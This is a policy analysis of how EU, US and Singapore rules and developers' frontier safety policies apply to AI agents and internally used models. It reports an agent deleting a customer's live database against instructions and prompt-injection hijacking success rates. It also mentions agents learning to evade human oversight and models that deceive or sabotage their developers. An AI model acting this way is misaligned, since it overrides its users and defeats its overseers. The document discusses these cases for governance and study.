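A company can use this boundary to defend one part of a product. Clearview AI built a facial recognition system from as many as three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, Clearview argued that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of faces. It kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute these outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the argument about components may have made little difference. But similar arguments could be made about E. The supplier could point out that its model only produces text, and E's maker could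 reply that the model chose every action.

### What the scaffold adds

A developer required to test its model has to pick a scaffold for the test, and its customers may build better ones. In *SWE-agent* (2024), John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues tested the same GPT-4 Turbo weights in three setups on 300 real problems from open-source software projects. The model solved 2.7% of the problems when a search program picked out files and the model wrote a fix in one go, 11% with an ordinary command line, and 18% with commands that the researchers had designed for searching and editing code.

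The performance of newer models also depends on their scaffolds. CORE-Bench, a test from Princeton University, measures whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from the original code and data. In December 2025 its creators reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with their own scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then corrected some grading errors, which raised the second score to about 95%. Anyone who saw only the first result would have concluded that the model failed at most of these tasks.

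Those experiments measure what an agent can do, but how much damage it can cause also depends on its permissions. In July 2025 a coding agent that the company Replit had built on other companies' models deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which reduced the risk without changing any model's weights.

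Attackers benefit from repeated attempts as well. In agent hijacking, somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read. When the US AI Safety Institute tested this in January 2025, its attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. A model's developer can train the model to resist such instructions, but the agent's maker decides which emails the agent reads and whether it can send money.

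### Who answers for system E in the EU?

The AI Act never mentions agents. The European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions of general-purpose AI models and AI systems sufficient to cover them, according to an answer on its help site, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* An agent usually contains a general-purpose AI model, and it usually has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The Commission calls this view "only preliminary" because the technology is changing quickly.

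*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent built on a third party's general-purpose model, such as E, creates two regulated objects, and that a different company may be responsible for each.

| Company | Role under the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary; risk management if the model poses systemic risk |
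| Maker of E | Provider of an AI system | No banned practices; notices to people; full high-risk duties if E has a high-risk purpose |
| Software firm that uses E | Deployer | Few, unless it uses E for a high-risk purpose |

The supplier's compliance does not cover E's maker. The AAIF, an industry foundation for agent standards, warns companies about this because several large suppliers now publish compliance material that customers could mistake for their own. E's maker would still be a provider if only its own staff used E, since the Act also covers companies that put a system into service for themselves. It would become a provider of the model as well only if it fine-tuned the model past the one-third threshold.

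The model's supplier has some responsibility for what agents do with it. If the model poses systemic risk, the supplier must consider its autonomous abilities and its use in agents when assessing risks. Autonomy and access to tools can also count in favour of designating a model as a systemic risk when it is below the compute threshold. But the supplier assesses agents in general, and may never learn that E's maker has given E the password to a customer's payment system.

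### When an agent becomes high-risk

Whether an agent is high-risk under the AI Act depends on its intended purpose, not its ability. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories by what they do, and find that a recruitment agent that ranks candidates is high-risk while a coding agent normally isn't, though the two may share a model and most of their design. An agent that processes invoices becomes high-risk if its purpose extends to judging people's creditworthiness.

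This leaves E outside the high-risk category even if the code it writes ends up somewhere dangerous. If an engineer uses E to write software for an insulin pump, that software has a safety function and must satisfy medical device law. But E is not a component of the pump, so the manufacturer has to catch E's mistakes in testing.

If a personnel office gives E access to 400 job applications and asks for a shortlist, somebody must then meet the high-risk requirements. Who that is depends on how E's maker has described the product. Three versions of E's marketing show how the European Commission interprets the Act's rule on intended purpose in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

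- In the first, every document limits E to software development. The personnel office has changed E's purpose, so the office becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties.
- In the second, E's maker advertises a digital worker for any office task and excludes nothing. The Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of E's intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. E's maker has the duties, even if no customer has yet used E for hiring.
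- In the third, the terms of service forbid hiring decisions but the website shows E sorting résumés. The Commission would disregard the exclusion because the rest of the presentation promotes the use.

DLA Piper (2026) contrasts the Commission's draft with a reading in which the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose, because only the user decides what to do with it. That reading is attractive for a product with thousands of possible uses, but it fits the statute less well, since the Act refers to the use intended "by the provider". The Commission's reading also stretches the word "intended", because it counts uses that the provider merely failed to rule out.

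Makers of general agents will probably write careful exclusions and follow them in their advertising. This would protect people if customers obeyed the exclusions, but if they didn't, the duties would pass to organisations like the personnel office, which may not realise that a single request has made it a provider. The draft is not binding. Its consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

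The draft also covers products that divide a decision among several agents. One agent might extract qualifications from each application, a second might compare them with the job description, and a third might rank the applicants. The first agent could look like a narrow procedural tool if its maker presented it alone. The European Commission would classify all three together as one high-risk system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A separate component that contributes nothing to the decision, such as an agent that books interview rooms, falls outside that system. Requiring a person to approve a system's output does not by itself remove the system from the high-risk category.

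If three companies supplied the three agents and an employer connected them, it is less clear who the provider would be. The employer seems the best candidate because it gave the combination its purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibilities are divided along the supply chain, and these may settle the question.

### Notices to people and to other machines

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people, including agents, so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty applies whatever the system's risk category. Article 50 doesn't apply to the supplier of a general-purpose model, though the Commission encourages suppliers to help.

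The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved in July, list coding agents among the systems the duty covers and leave out tools that only auto-complete code. A programmer who starts E obviously knows that it is AI. But suppose E finds a fault in a free software library and sends a proposed repair to the volunteer who maintains it. The volunteer did not choose to deal with a machine, and may spend an evening answering its messages. E must tell the volunteer that it is an AI agent and on whose behalf it is acting.

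Naming the person or company behind the agent goes further than the Act, which only requires that people know they are interacting with an AI system. Mayer Brown says the duty may therefore be broader than providers expected. The addition makes sense for agents that book, buy or negotiate, because a person who receives an offer needs to know who will be bound by it. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court could hold that the Act requires less.

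A maker often can't predict who its agent will interact with. In that case, the Commission expects the maker to design the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or relies on another agent's output.

Agents that deal only with other machines are outside this duty. If E asks a testing agent to run some checks and uses the results itself, neither has to announce what it is. The exclusion covers exchanges whose outputs are not meant to reach a person. It would probably not cover an agent that sends an offer to a supplier's ordering agent if the ordering agent passes the offer to a sales clerk, because the Commission applies the duty to agents that reach people through other agents.

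The exclusion is reasonable because the notice is meant to help people judge how far to trust what they are told. The AAIF points out that the exclusion removes only the notice requirement. If two agents exchange data about a loan applicant and reject the application, the high-risk and data protection rules can still apply, even though neither agent spoke to the applicant.

Article 50 has no general exemption for free software. Someone who releases a complete agent under an open-source licence must provide the same notices as a company that sells one. Someone who publishes only a scaffold, with no model connected, may not have released an AI system, and the Commission leaves such free components outside Article 50. The company that connects the scaffold to a model and offers the result would be the provider, so the duty would fall on it. A widely used scaffold can therefore raise the abilities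 of many models without its author having any duties under Article 50.

### Wrapper companies under American law

The American laws on frontier models cover only the company that trained the model. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same test as California's law, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies which only use, host, license or build applications on another company's model are not frontier developers under the act, even if they access the model through an API (a connection that lets one program call another).

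E's maker could therefore earn $2 billion a year and have millions of users without having to produce a safety framework, a transparency report or an incident report under these laws. If it trained its own frontier model, the same revenue would put it in the strictest tier. The laws make this distinction because they target catastrophes that depend on rare abilities, and the company that trained the model is best placed to find out whether the model has them. Covering every wrapper would add thousands of small firms, most of which could say little about whether a supplier's model can help make a pathogen.

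The scaffold experiments weaken that argument, because an ability can be absent in the developer's tests but present in a customer's product. New York's definition of catastrophic risk partly allows for this. It excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software only if the model did not materially contribute. The model normally chooses each step in an agent, so it would be hard to argue that the model did not materially contribute. A large frontier developer should therefore consider what its model could do inside a product like E.

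That consideration covers only catastrophes, and an agent that wipes out one company's records does far less harm than these laws require for a catastrophe. For ordinary harm, people have to rely on laws that apply based on what a product does, regardless of who trained the model.

For example, the hiring laws of New York City and Illinois can apply to an employer that ranks applicants with E. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates whoever offers a companion chatbot to users. An operator that uses another company's model must still tell users they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. SB 243 would not cover E, because E is not a companion chatbot.

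Consumer protection law is broader. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" built partly on a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed like a human lawyer. Although another company had trained the model, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

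California also changed its civil law in 2025, partly with agents in mind. Under AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If E deleted a customer's database, the customer could sue E's maker under ordinary contract or negligence law, and the maker could not use E's autonomy as a defense. The maker could still argue that the customer had given E too much access.

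These laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong. None requires E's maker to test E before release for the dangers that frontier laws address, or to tell a regulator what E can do.

### Does the AI Act need a category for agents?

Nannini and colleagues think legislators deliberately left the word "agent" out of the AI Act. Legislators chose to regulate systems by function so that they would not have to rewrite the definition whenever engineers changed the design. An agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, and the part about influencing physical or virtual environments fits especially well. Their objections are mostly about what happens after a system is found to meet the definition.

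An agent can change while in use. Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on its past decisions. A recruiter often overrules its low scores for graduates of a local university, and after six months the agent has begun to favour them, though nobody has released an update. Under the EU AI Act, a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment can be a "substantial modification", which may require a new assessment. Changes the provider planned for do not count. If the provider can't trace how the agent's behaviour has changed, it can't tell whether the change is one it planned for. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot at present meet the Act's requirements.

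The Act covers the high-risk agent, and its maker cannot lawfully sell it until the maker finds a way to trace its changes. An agent that changes in the same way but has no high-risk purpose is not subject to this restriction.

They also argue that a maker must limit an agent's privileges with controls outside the model. An instruction not to open the payroll file works only if the model obeys it, and a hijacker may get the model to ignore it. Software that never gives the agent the payroll password does not have this weakness. Human oversight can also fail, because an agent trained with rewards may learn to avoid the steps at which a person could stop it.

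Another critic, The Future Society, a policy group cited by Nannini and colleagues, concluded that the Act's supporting standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues also report a wider complaint among legal scholars that the Act assumes a finished product with a stable level of risk and fixed roles for each company, whereas an agent adapts, delegates work and acts through other firms' tools. Their paper, published in April 2026, found no AI Office guidance specifically on agents. The Commission's guidelines on transparency and its draft guidelines on high-risk systems have since partly filled that gap, but neither explains when drift in an agent's behaviour makes it a substantially modified system.

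The argument against a separate category for agents is that two sets of duties already cover them. The maker of an agent with a dangerous purpose must manage its risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight. The developer of a powerful model must assess what agents could do with it. The AAIF notes that, for a high-risk agent, the Act also requires suppliers to agree in writing to give the maker the information and technical help it needs. A separate category would add a third set of duties and a new dispute about which products belong in it.

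This works well for a recruitment agent built on a leading model, where both sets of duties apply. It works badly for E if its maker uses an open-weight model that is below the systemic-risk threshold and has not been designated. E's maker does not have to do a risk assessment under the Act because E's purpose is not high-risk, and the model's developer does not have to do one either. Even if E had permission to change the live servers of a thousand companies, the Act would require little more than a notice to the people it talks to.

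Other EU laws cover some of what is left. Data protection law applies if E handles personal data. Nannini and colleagues add that the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, can apply if E's code goes into such products. The revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They advise makers to first list every action the agent can take, every system it connects to and everyone it affects, because those facts determine which laws apply, not whether the product is called an "agent".

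### How NIST and Singapore define an agent

Two governments have nevertheless written definitions, both for non-binding documents. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), NIST asked the public how to keep agents secure. It described an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". It limited the request to systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves, and excluded chatbots and document-search tools that do not act autonomously.

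Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is more tentative. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, updated in June) accepts that there is no consensus on a definition and instead lists features that agents usually share, such as some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal set by a user. IMDA recognises that some agents follow fixed rules, but it concentrates on those built on generative models.

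The European Commission's informal description is the loosest of the three. It refers to an ability to take in information from the environment and act in ways that may affect it, such as calling a software function.

| Product | NIST's request | Singapore's framework | European Commission's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that looks up company documents | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| Research agent that searches the web and writes a report for its user | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
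| System E | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Office robot that follows hand-written rules | No | An agent, but not the framework's focus | Probably not an AI system |

The research agent shows the main difference. IMDA gives searching the web as an example of an action. NIST looks for a lasting change outside the system, which reading a page doesn't cause. NIST's test suits a request about security, because an agent that can alter files or send payments does more damage when somebody hijacks it. But a read-only agent can still do harm, for example by giving its user a false report about a job applicant.

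The replies to NIST resembled the Commission's position on agents. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that agents are distinguished from other AI by their capacity for autonomous action, not by their underlying model. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that most respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one for agents. These respondents included Amazon and Microsoft, which sell agents and would have to follow any new framework. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that established practices need adapting to meet them.

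IMDA goes beyond a yes-or-no definition by describing agents along two dimensions. An agent's action-space is what its tools and permissions let it do. Its autonomy is the extent to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. A copy of E that works for hours without supervision inside a sealed test environment has high autonomy and a small action-space. Another copy might have less autonomy because it needs approval for every command, but a larger action-space because it can access a hospital's live servers. Both use the same model and scaffold, and all three descriptions classify them as agents, but a mistake by the second could stop a hospital from working.

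## Which models do developers' own safety policies cover?

The company that supplies system E's model has probably written its own rules about when to test the model. Twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published frontier safety policies that describe when they will check a model for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. Each developer defines which models its policy covers, decides which of its models meet that definition, and can change the definition later. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under the law.

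### What starts an assessment

Developers tie assessments to a rise in compute, a jump in capability, a release or the passage of time. Early policies relied heavily on compute. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more performant" than earlier ones, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as additional training operations, so a developer that doubles its operations and uses methods twice as efficient reaches a factor of four. OpenAI's 2023 policy used a similar measure with a factor of two, and Google DeepMind's 2024 policy used a factor of six.

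Anthropic's old policy also required an assessment after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate their effect.

Anthropic dropped both triggers when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that cover all its deployed models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' policies and found that Anthropic announced the new schedule without mentioning that it had removed the fourfold trigger.

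One clear advantage of a schedule over a compute trigger is that it brings an old model back for assessment after it has gained new tools or a better scaffold, even without further training. But a model released just after one report could wait months for the next, which makes Anthropic's updates between reports important. Anthropic revised its approach to these updates in May 2026, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic (2026)).

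Anthropic had promised to publish a report on the risk that each future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" might sabotage its developer's work. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model was below the relevant threshold. It explained that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold had become difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

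Elapsed time is much easier to check than whether one model clearly exceeds another. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Nobody could identify a three-day delay if the deadline depended on a comparison between models. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed testing, and clarified how to measure it.

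OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

The framework applies to a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. This includes new frontier models and agents that substantially extend what AI can do. It can also include releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the change makes the earlier assessment out of date. But OpenAI adds in a footnote that models it fine-tunes or distils from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Zhu points out that the framework's twelve-item list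 of changes doesn't mention this.

The footnote makes sense for a smaller, cheaper copy of a model that OpenAI has already tested, but less so for a version fine-tuned on virology, since that training could improve the ability that was lacking when OpenAI tested the original. The word "ordinarily" allows OpenAI to test such a version more thoroughly but doesn't require it to.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that meet California's definition of a frontier model or the EU's definition of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Unlike the Preparedness Framework's, its scope therefore depends on compute thresholds set in law. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its reports on its most capable models.

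In this document, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better scaffolds may bring out more capability. OpenAI may reassess a model if the company's own integrations materially increase the risk. A customer built E's scaffold, so it is not one of those integrations. OpenAI could still reassess the model if it had reason to believe that the risk had materially changed, but it would first have to learn what E can do.

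Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is organised around critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Google DeepMind aims to detect these levels "throughout the model lifecycle", so the framework can cover a model that has been fine-tuned or given new tools, but the phrase does not specify which changes require new tests. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before a broad release.

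The wording of a capability level also affects coverage. One of Google DeepMind's levels concerned AI that makes AI progress substantially faster, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020–2024. In September 2025 the company replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates" and dropped the "2x" example, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions (Google DeepMind (2025)). The new wording would make it easier for the company to argue that AI that doubled the pace of research had not reached the level. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the April 2026 update an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

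xAI uses the calendar as its main trigger. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) commits to a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and says that it may run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model or when new integrations materially increase risk. The framework that xAI (2025) published in December had covered the company's "AI models, such as Grok". The June version covers its "frontier AI models, such as Grok", without defining "frontier".

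| Policy | Main trigger | Fine-tuned version | New tools or scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Risk Report every three to six months | In the next report once deployed, unless Anthropic acts sooner | In the next report, unless Anthropic acts sooner |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Deployment that might reach a new threshold | Ordinarily no new safeguards if the original was below High | Covered if the earlier assessment no longer fits |
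| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Release, plus a check every six months | May lead to a lighter evaluation | May lead to reassessment if risk materially increases |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Signs that a model is approaching a critical level | Covered in principle | Covered in principle |
| xAI, June 2026 framework | Full assessment at least once a year | May lead to a smaller evaluation | May lead to a smaller evaluation if risk materially increases |

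### GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, the safety report that normally accompanies its models. A spokesperson said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model," so it would not get one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). No American statute defined a frontier model at the time, so OpenAI could decide what the term meant.

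GPT-4.1 outperformed some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming, but the company's reasoning models were stronger overall, so whether it was at the frontier depends on the comparison. Critics thought OpenAI was lowering its transparency standards. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler pointed out that safety reports were voluntary, so each company could choose when to publish one.

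The security firm SplxAI tested GPT-4.1 and found that instructions written for the older GPT-4o did not carry over safely. Its researchers needed four to five hours to write a prompt that worked. One of them, Jurinčić, told CyberScoop that he saw less of a difference than OpenAI did between testing frontier models and testing fine-tuned ones. OpenAI kept comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses, so he expected many customers to switch. For those customers, the risk came from how GPT-4.1 differed from GPT-4o, whether or not OpenAI had a stronger model.

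OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, argued that the model introduced no new modality, such as video, or new way of interacting with it, and was not more intelligent than o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model. This is a workable test for whether a model has unprecedented abilities, but a cheaper model may never count as frontier under it, even though companies often give their cheaper models to the most people. In the same month, OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 mini to all ChatGPT users.

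OpenAI also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish results there regularly, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. The hub covers topics such as harmful content, jailbreaks and factual errors. These results are useful to a business choosing a model, but a system card can also explain how the company tested for dangerous biological or cyber abilities and why it released the model.

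SB 53 would probably not have required a report on GPT-4.1 either, because Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-4.5, apparently a much larger model, is below California's threshold. The statute does prevent a company from calling a model above that threshold "not a frontier model".

### GPT-5.3-Codex: one condition or two?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied that rating as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of violating its framework and therefore SB 53.

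The accusation concerned safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, but the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so did not need the safeguards, although they were mandatory under the Midas Project's reading.

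The additional condition in OpenAI's version made coverage depend on long-range autonomy, an ability that OpenAI could not measure well. OpenAI's framework places long-range autonomy among its "research categories", which The Decoder describes as areas that researchers understand poorly or lack adequate ways to evaluate. There is still a reasonable argument for the condition, because a model that finds security flaws but loses track of long tasks seems less likely to carry out a plan against its developer.

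OpenAI conceded to Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. Someone who had read only the framework could not have known which interpretation OpenAI would use. It is also debatable whether the safety report clarified the rule or changed it. Under SB 53, a developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if it materially modifies its framework, but not if it only explains what the existing text means.

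OpenAI's High classification was precautionary, which complicates the case against the company. If that classification always brings every associated duty, a company that is unsure about a model has a reason to wait for stronger evidence before applying it. A narrower rule could make companies more willing to apply it early, though OpenAI could have written that rule into the framework before releasing the model.

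The dispute resurfaced in July 2026, when safety experts suggested that the behaviour of OpenAI's "rogue" models might mean the company had already crossed its own red lines. Fortune (2026) mentioned the February accusation and OpenAI's denial. In August, OpenAI applied similar caution to the higher threshold, announcing after tests of Astra, then an upcoming model, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)).

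### How SB 53 makes a policy binding

Companies wrote the first safety policies voluntarily. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models, and to review it at least once a year (Morrison Foerster, 2025). California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

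A company can therefore face a fine for breaking a promise that SB 53 did not require it to make. For example, if a developer's framework says it will retest a model whenever it adds a new tool, the developer violates SB 53 by adding a web browser without retesting. A competitor that promised to retest only when it "considers this appropriate" could lawfully add the same browser without retesting.

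SB 53 applies to the framework that a company adopts to comply with it, which may not be the company's best-known policy. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary (Anthropic). OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach but designates the newer Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026).

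This division probably weakens any future complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. The mitigation section of OpenAI's newer framework has no rule linking high cyber capability to safeguards against a deceptive model. Instead, it commits OpenAI to measures "as appropriate" that reduce risk to acceptable levels. The Midas Project could still argue that the two documents belong together, since OpenAI writes that they jointly describe its practices, but it would first have to show that a promise in the voluntary document is binding.

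The separation also has a practical justification, because if any sentence in a voluntary policy could lead to a fine, companies would have a reason to remove the most ambitious commitments. Anthropic says its voluntary policy reflects what it believes best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law.

### When is a model "substantially modified"?

SB 53 requires a developer to publish another transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model (Goodwin 2025). According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a large developer must describe in its framework how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", because the statute does not define the phrase. This gives developers more freedom than SB 1047's numerical threshold for fine-tuning would have.

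OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not use the phrase "substantially modified". The closest thing to a definition is its passage on updating model reports, which OpenAI treats as equivalent to California's transparency reports. OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the model's risks have been "materially undermined". One example it gives is further training that materially changes the model's capabilities.

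But OpenAI limits this commitment to models subject to the EU's AI Act. In a separate passage, it says it "may" run lighter evaluations after releasing an updated model, to decide whether a report needs updating. Neither passage establishes which updates require a new report in California. The six-monthly check also has exceptions. For example, OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

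xAI's June framework does not use the phrase either. Its passage on smaller evaluations closely follows the wording of OpenAI's, which appeared a month earlier, and both companies draw on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. xAI adds serious incidents to the list of triggers. It promises to document the results of its assessments, but not to publish a new report after any particular kind of change.

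Suppose OpenAI and xAI each fine-tune a frontier model to plan chemistry experiments better, and its test scores rise by a fifth. OpenAI would have to decide whether the change was material. xAI could treat the release as a reason to run a smaller evaluation, then decide whether the result justified a new report. Neither framework includes a number or a worked example that would let an outsider predict the company's decision. A company that publishes a system card with every release may meet the duty anyway, but OpenAI chose not to publish one for GPT-4.1.

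A regulator could argue that these passages do not explain how the companies decide what is substantial. The companies could reply that the statute requires them to describe their approach, and that judging case by case is an approach. If courts accepted that reply, the requirement would have little effect.

### Should developers write these definitions?

Developers can see how a training method changes a model before legislators and other outsiders know the method exists. Anthropic argues that safety practices are still at an early stage and that transparency standards should be able to change as companies learn more. Its own safety policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, which supports this argument. A statute that copied the first version would have required a testing schedule that Anthropic abandoned within 13 months.

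Companies also increasingly update models without retraining them from scratch, and fully assessing each update would take time from people who could be studying larger risks. A developer can test minor updates lightly and major ones thoroughly, but a legislator would have to define the difference in advance.

Defenders can also point out that SB 53 passed because it was modest. Although the bill left most of the wording to companies, California Assembly staff still recorded opposition from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Anthropic endorsed the bill, arguing that it would make developers publicly accountable for their own commitments. The company later wrote that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

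Zhu provides some evidence about that claim by tracing 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. Where the developer had published an explanation of the revision, readers could not fully identify 64% of material changes from it, because it either left out the change or mentioned only its general subject. For changes to triggers and thresholds, the figure was 60%. The overall share was 67% in revisions published after SB 53 took effect and 60% in earlier ones, but there are too few revisions to say whether the law made a difference.

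Three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. These findings depend on many close judgments about wording. AI models did much of the classifying and all the reliability checks, and they often disagreed about whether a developer had fully announced a change. The general pattern held when other models classified a sample, but no second person checked the classifications.

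In March 2025 Meta replaced its safety policy with a new file that had the same version number but a narrower scope. The original covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The new file omitted the words "match or", so it did not cover a model that only equalled the most advanced ones. Meta replaced the whole document in April 2026.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless company could therefore lead a more careful one to lower its standards. Critics singled out this provision, Fortune (2025) reported, though OpenAI did at least announce it in its list of changes.

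The most serious problem is that SB 53 makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. In December 2025, xAI's framework allowed deployment only if a model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. The June 2026 version replaced this limit with a requirement that xAI judge the risks "acceptable". Zhu found no published explanation for the change, although SB 53 requires developers to justify material modifications, without defining the term. xAI may have had good reasons to drop the number, since 50% is an odd limit for dishonesty. But under the June wording, xAI could release a model that lied on 60% of the test if it judged the risk acceptable, which the December condition would have prevented.

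## Are unreleased models and their incidents covered?

A developer's own policy can cover a model before release, but many legal duties begin only when the company supplies the model to someone else. System F, the very large model that its developer uses only internally, can therefore do a lot of work before those duties apply.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that a developer's internal copy of a model can be riskier than the copy it sells. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let these models edit experimental code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Customers and independent researchers cannot report problems with a model they have never used, so regulators depend on what the developer tells them.

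### When is a model "deployed"?

California's SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party, but excludes lending it to an outside laboratory mainly for testing. F is therefore not deployed, and its developer does not have to publish a transparency report on it.

Other duties in SB 53 begin earlier. The law covers F's developer from the start of training. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also review its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally".

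Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The public cannot see these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments, but legislators replaced this requirement with confidential summaries to answer the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly analysis.

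New York's amended RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use. It also requires large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services every two years. Officials learn from registration which companies the law covers, but not which unreleased models those companies have.

Under the EU AI Act, a company "places on the market" a model when it first supplies it in the EU, and "puts into service" a system when it supplies it for first use, including its own use. Under recital 97, a model also counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. This can include a model that nobody outside the company can obtain. Staff need an interface and tools to use such a model, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in use inside a company.

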